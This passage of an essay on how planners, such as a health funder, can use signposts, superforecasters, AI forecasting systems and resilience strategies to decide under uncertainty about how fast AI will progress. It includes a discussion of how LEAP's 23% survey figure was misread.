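London can expect decades of warning because the sea rises slowly. AI may give much less. A new model doubled METR's record within three weeks of LEAP's spring survey opening. A signpost is useful only if it appears early enough for the planner to respond. If home diagnostic software takes five years to go from its first licence to common use, and the funder needs two years to retrain her nurses, she can wait for the licence and still have three years to spare. If the software spreads in eighteen months, she needs an earlier signpost, such as good results in a large trial. Earlier signposts tend to be less reliable, since many products that do well in trials never reach patients.

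A signpost must also be able to change the decision. Suppose a planner facing the two plans above gives rapid change a 50% chance. She thinks a signpost has an 80% chance of appearing by 2029 if change is rapid and a 20% chance if it is slow. If it appears, her probability of rapid change rises to 80% and she should choose the quick plan. If it doesn't, her probability falls to 20% and she should choose the long-lived one. Waiting for the signpost gives her an expected payoff of 69 (0.5 × 52 + 0.5 × 86), compared with 65 if she commits to the long-lived plan today, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay reduces her payoff by less than 4.

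If the signpost appeared in 60% of rapid worlds and 40% of slow ones, it could move her probability of a rapid world only to 60% or 40%. Both are below two thirds, so watching for the signpost would not change her choice of the long-lived plan. Many AI benchmarks may be just as unhelpful for planning in other fields. A higher score is evidence of AI progress, but it may be little help in predicting whether a rural clinic will still have patients.

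She should write down the measure, the threshold, the date and her response before the evidence arrives. Otherwise she can easily explain away a result that would require her to close a programme she likes.

### Questions that superforecasters can answer

Forecasting signposts is close to the work that earned superforecasters their title. The question "Will a regulator in East Africa license software to diagnose malaria without a health worker by the end of 2029?" has a deadline and an observable answer, and forecasters can look up how long regulators took to review similar products. Superforecasters can update the probability every few months, so the funder can see whether it is approaching her threshold.

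Superforecasters can also make conditional forecasts, which help a planner estimate how each of her options would turn out. She might ask how many patients a typical clinic will treat in 2035 if regulators license the software by 2030, and how many if they don't. The difference may not be due to the licence alone, because countries that license software early may also have richer patients and better hospitals, which would reduce demand for her clinics anyway. She can still use the forecasts to plan for either case, but someone deciding whether to campaign for a licence would need evidence about what the licence itself would change.

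To combine forecasters' judgements, organisers should collect each person's answer before any discussion, so that a confident speaker does not sway everyone. The forecasters can then exchange reasons and revise their answers, and organisers can take the median, which in the XPT was more accurate than most individuals. A median can be too cautious if people hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose three people start at 50%, each learns something different, and each moves to 70%. If their evidence is independent, someone who knew all of it should be at about 93%, since the odds multiply (2.33³ is about 12.7 to 1). If all three had read the same news report, 70% would be right. Organisers therefore need to know what evidence each person used.

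Superforecasters may be most useful for checking specialists' assumptions. A malaria researcher might give a new vaccine a 90% chance of reaching most children by 2035 because its early trials went well. A superforecaster could ask how likely the vaccine is to pass its final trial, be licensed, get funding and be supplied in sufficient quantity. If each step has an 80% chance given that the previous steps succeed, the overall chance is only 41%. The researcher may know why one of those steps is nearly certain, and they could then include that in the forecast.

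No one has yet shown that superforecasters can forecast accurately decades ahead. Tetlock's 25-year study scored specialists and educated generalists, not superforecasters, and near-term accuracy in the XPT did not predict what people thought about 2100. The evidence is also thin for events that have no base rate. If one forecaster gives rare disasters a 1% chance and another gives them a 3% chance, they would expect one and three disasters in a hundred independent cases. Two disasters would fit both forecasts about equally well. For human extinction, there is no series of cases to check. A field's planners can still ask for such forecasts, but they should treat them as informed opinions and avoid plans that work only if the number is right.

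### What LEAP's 23% meant

Even a skilled forecaster's answer is misleading if the planner misunderstands the question. When the Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP's first results in November 2025, it presented the 23% figure for rapid progress as a probability, until readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the question was about what share of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030.

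An expert's own probability of rapid progress can differ greatly from the share of panellists she expects to vote for it. Suppose she thinks that 90% of panellists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and that 20% will choose it even if progress is not. If she answers 23% in the survey, her own probability of rapid progress is only about 4%, because 0.04 × 90 + 0.96 × 20 is about 23. Another expert, who trusts the panel to be unanimous and correct, could give the same answer because her own probability is 23%. In the earlier example of three health grants, the funder would switch from deworming to trial capacity at about 14%, so the two experts' probabilities would lead the funder to different grants.

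The best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the same votes as in the earlier calculation. She should answer 36% only if the penalty is the square of the error. If the penalty is the size of the error, her best answer is the median, 20%. Few respondents would have worked this out in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted he had misread the question, and there is no way to tell how many others did.

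A smaller problem was that respondents had to choose the "best matching" of three scenarios, so a panellist in 2030 could choose "rapid" even if the world lacked some of the abilities in that scenario's description. A planner who quoted the figure as the chance that all of those abilities would exist would overstate that chance.

The institute corrected its report but defended asking the question that way. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but organisers can count a panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. Asking about the panel also separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from what she expects her peers to conclude. The institute added, fairly, that the report's main findings relied on many other questions. One critic suggested asking for each person's own probability as well as a forecast of the votes. Planners would then get the number they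 want, and organisers could still score the vote forecasts.

A planner who commissions forecasts can easily test a question's wording by asking a few respondents to explain it in their own words and to say how they would answer if they were certain that progress would be rapid. If the question means what readers assumed, the respondents should say 100%.

### Scoring answers about distant years

With its question, LEAP tried to score something that has no clear answer. For questions about 2076, a forecaster also may not live to collect a reward. At 5% interest, a promise of $100 in fifty years is worth about $9 today, which is little reason to spend a day on research.

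One solution is to reward people for predicting other people's answers, as the XPT and LEAP did in different ways. This produces a score within years or even weeks, but the score measures agreement.

Organisers can also check whether a person's answers are consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives AI-caused catastrophe a 20% chance by 2060. She also gives a 30% chance that a certain warning sign will appear by 2030, and says its appearance would raise her estimate to 50%. Her estimate if the sign doesn't appear must be about 7%, since 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 7 is about 20. If she says she would stay at 20% without the sign, at least one of her numbers is wrong. Such checks can expose careless thinking before 2060, although a consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong.

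A third method is to break the distant question into nearer ones. An organiser who wants to know whether rural clinics will be obsolete by 2050 can ask for forecasts of clinic visits, software licences and nurses' pay in 2028, which can be scored much sooner. The scores identify people who understand how health care is changing now, but they cannot show that those people will understand what happens after a break with past trends, which is what the planner most wants to know.

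### AI forecasters

AI systems may soon do much of this forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests language models on events that have not yet happened, so they cannot have learned the answers in training. In October 2025 the institute reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of about 0.08 for superforecasters and 0.10 for the best model. Extending the trend suggested that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from the end of 2025 to early 2028. A system built by the British start-up Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants in a Metaculus tournament in summer 2025.

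Cost may matter more to planners than a small difference in accuracy. A charity could not pay superforecasters to estimate staffing, drug supply and electricity in each of 400 districts every week, but an AI system could do that cheaply. It could also check thousands of related questions for consistency and report which signposts had changed.

The existing scores mostly cover questions that resolved within months. A system that matches superforecasters on those questions is, like them, unproven on forecasts decades ahead. Asking several AI systems may add less than asking several people, since models trained on similar text can make the same error. Developers sometimes test systems on past events to get results faster, but a model's training data may cover those events, or its search tool may find articles written afterwards. A planner should give more weight to forecasts recorded before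 anyone knew the answer.

### Resilience instead of prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should rely much less on forecasts of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will spread only as fast as organisations, laws and habits can change, so its full effects will take decades, as electricity's did. They had earlier argued that estimates of AI's risk to human survival are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past cases and no accepted theory to calculate them from.

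Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it whatever its source. Their proposals include better cyber defences, reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistle-blowers and more technical experts in government. Most of these would be useful whether AI progressed quickly or slowly. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies as a safety measure, partly because one failure could then affect everyone.

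For a health planner, this might mean clinics that can work without the internet, nurses with broad training, and several sources of funding. She could justify all three without an opinion about AGI, since power cuts, epidemics and cancelled grants already happen.

One reply is that resilience works only if people survive and their institutions can recover, so it does nothing after extinction and little if people have permanently lost control of their governments. Someone who thinks there is a substantial chance of those outcomes will want to prevent them, even if that means less competition and openness. The case for relying on recovery itself depends partly on a forecast that AI will spread slowly. If several disasters came within a year, a country might not recover from one before the next.

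Resilience also costs money, and a planner needs some idea of the probabilities to decide how much to buy. Suppose a resilient version of the long-lived plan has a payoff of 82 if change is slow and 45 if it is rapid. Its maximum regret is 18, lower than that of either original plan, and it has the highest expected payoff if the chance of rapid change is between about 55% and 81%. If that chance is 20%, however, its expected payoff is about 11 units lower than the ordinary long-lived plan's. For a funder, this could mean building fewer clinics to equip each one for rapid change that probably won't happen.

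In a joint essay in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed on three points with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, that the world would not be normal if that happened and companies deployed it within a decade, and that governments should become better at tracking AI's progress. Planners on either side could therefore watch many of the same signposts, even though they would start with very different probabilities.
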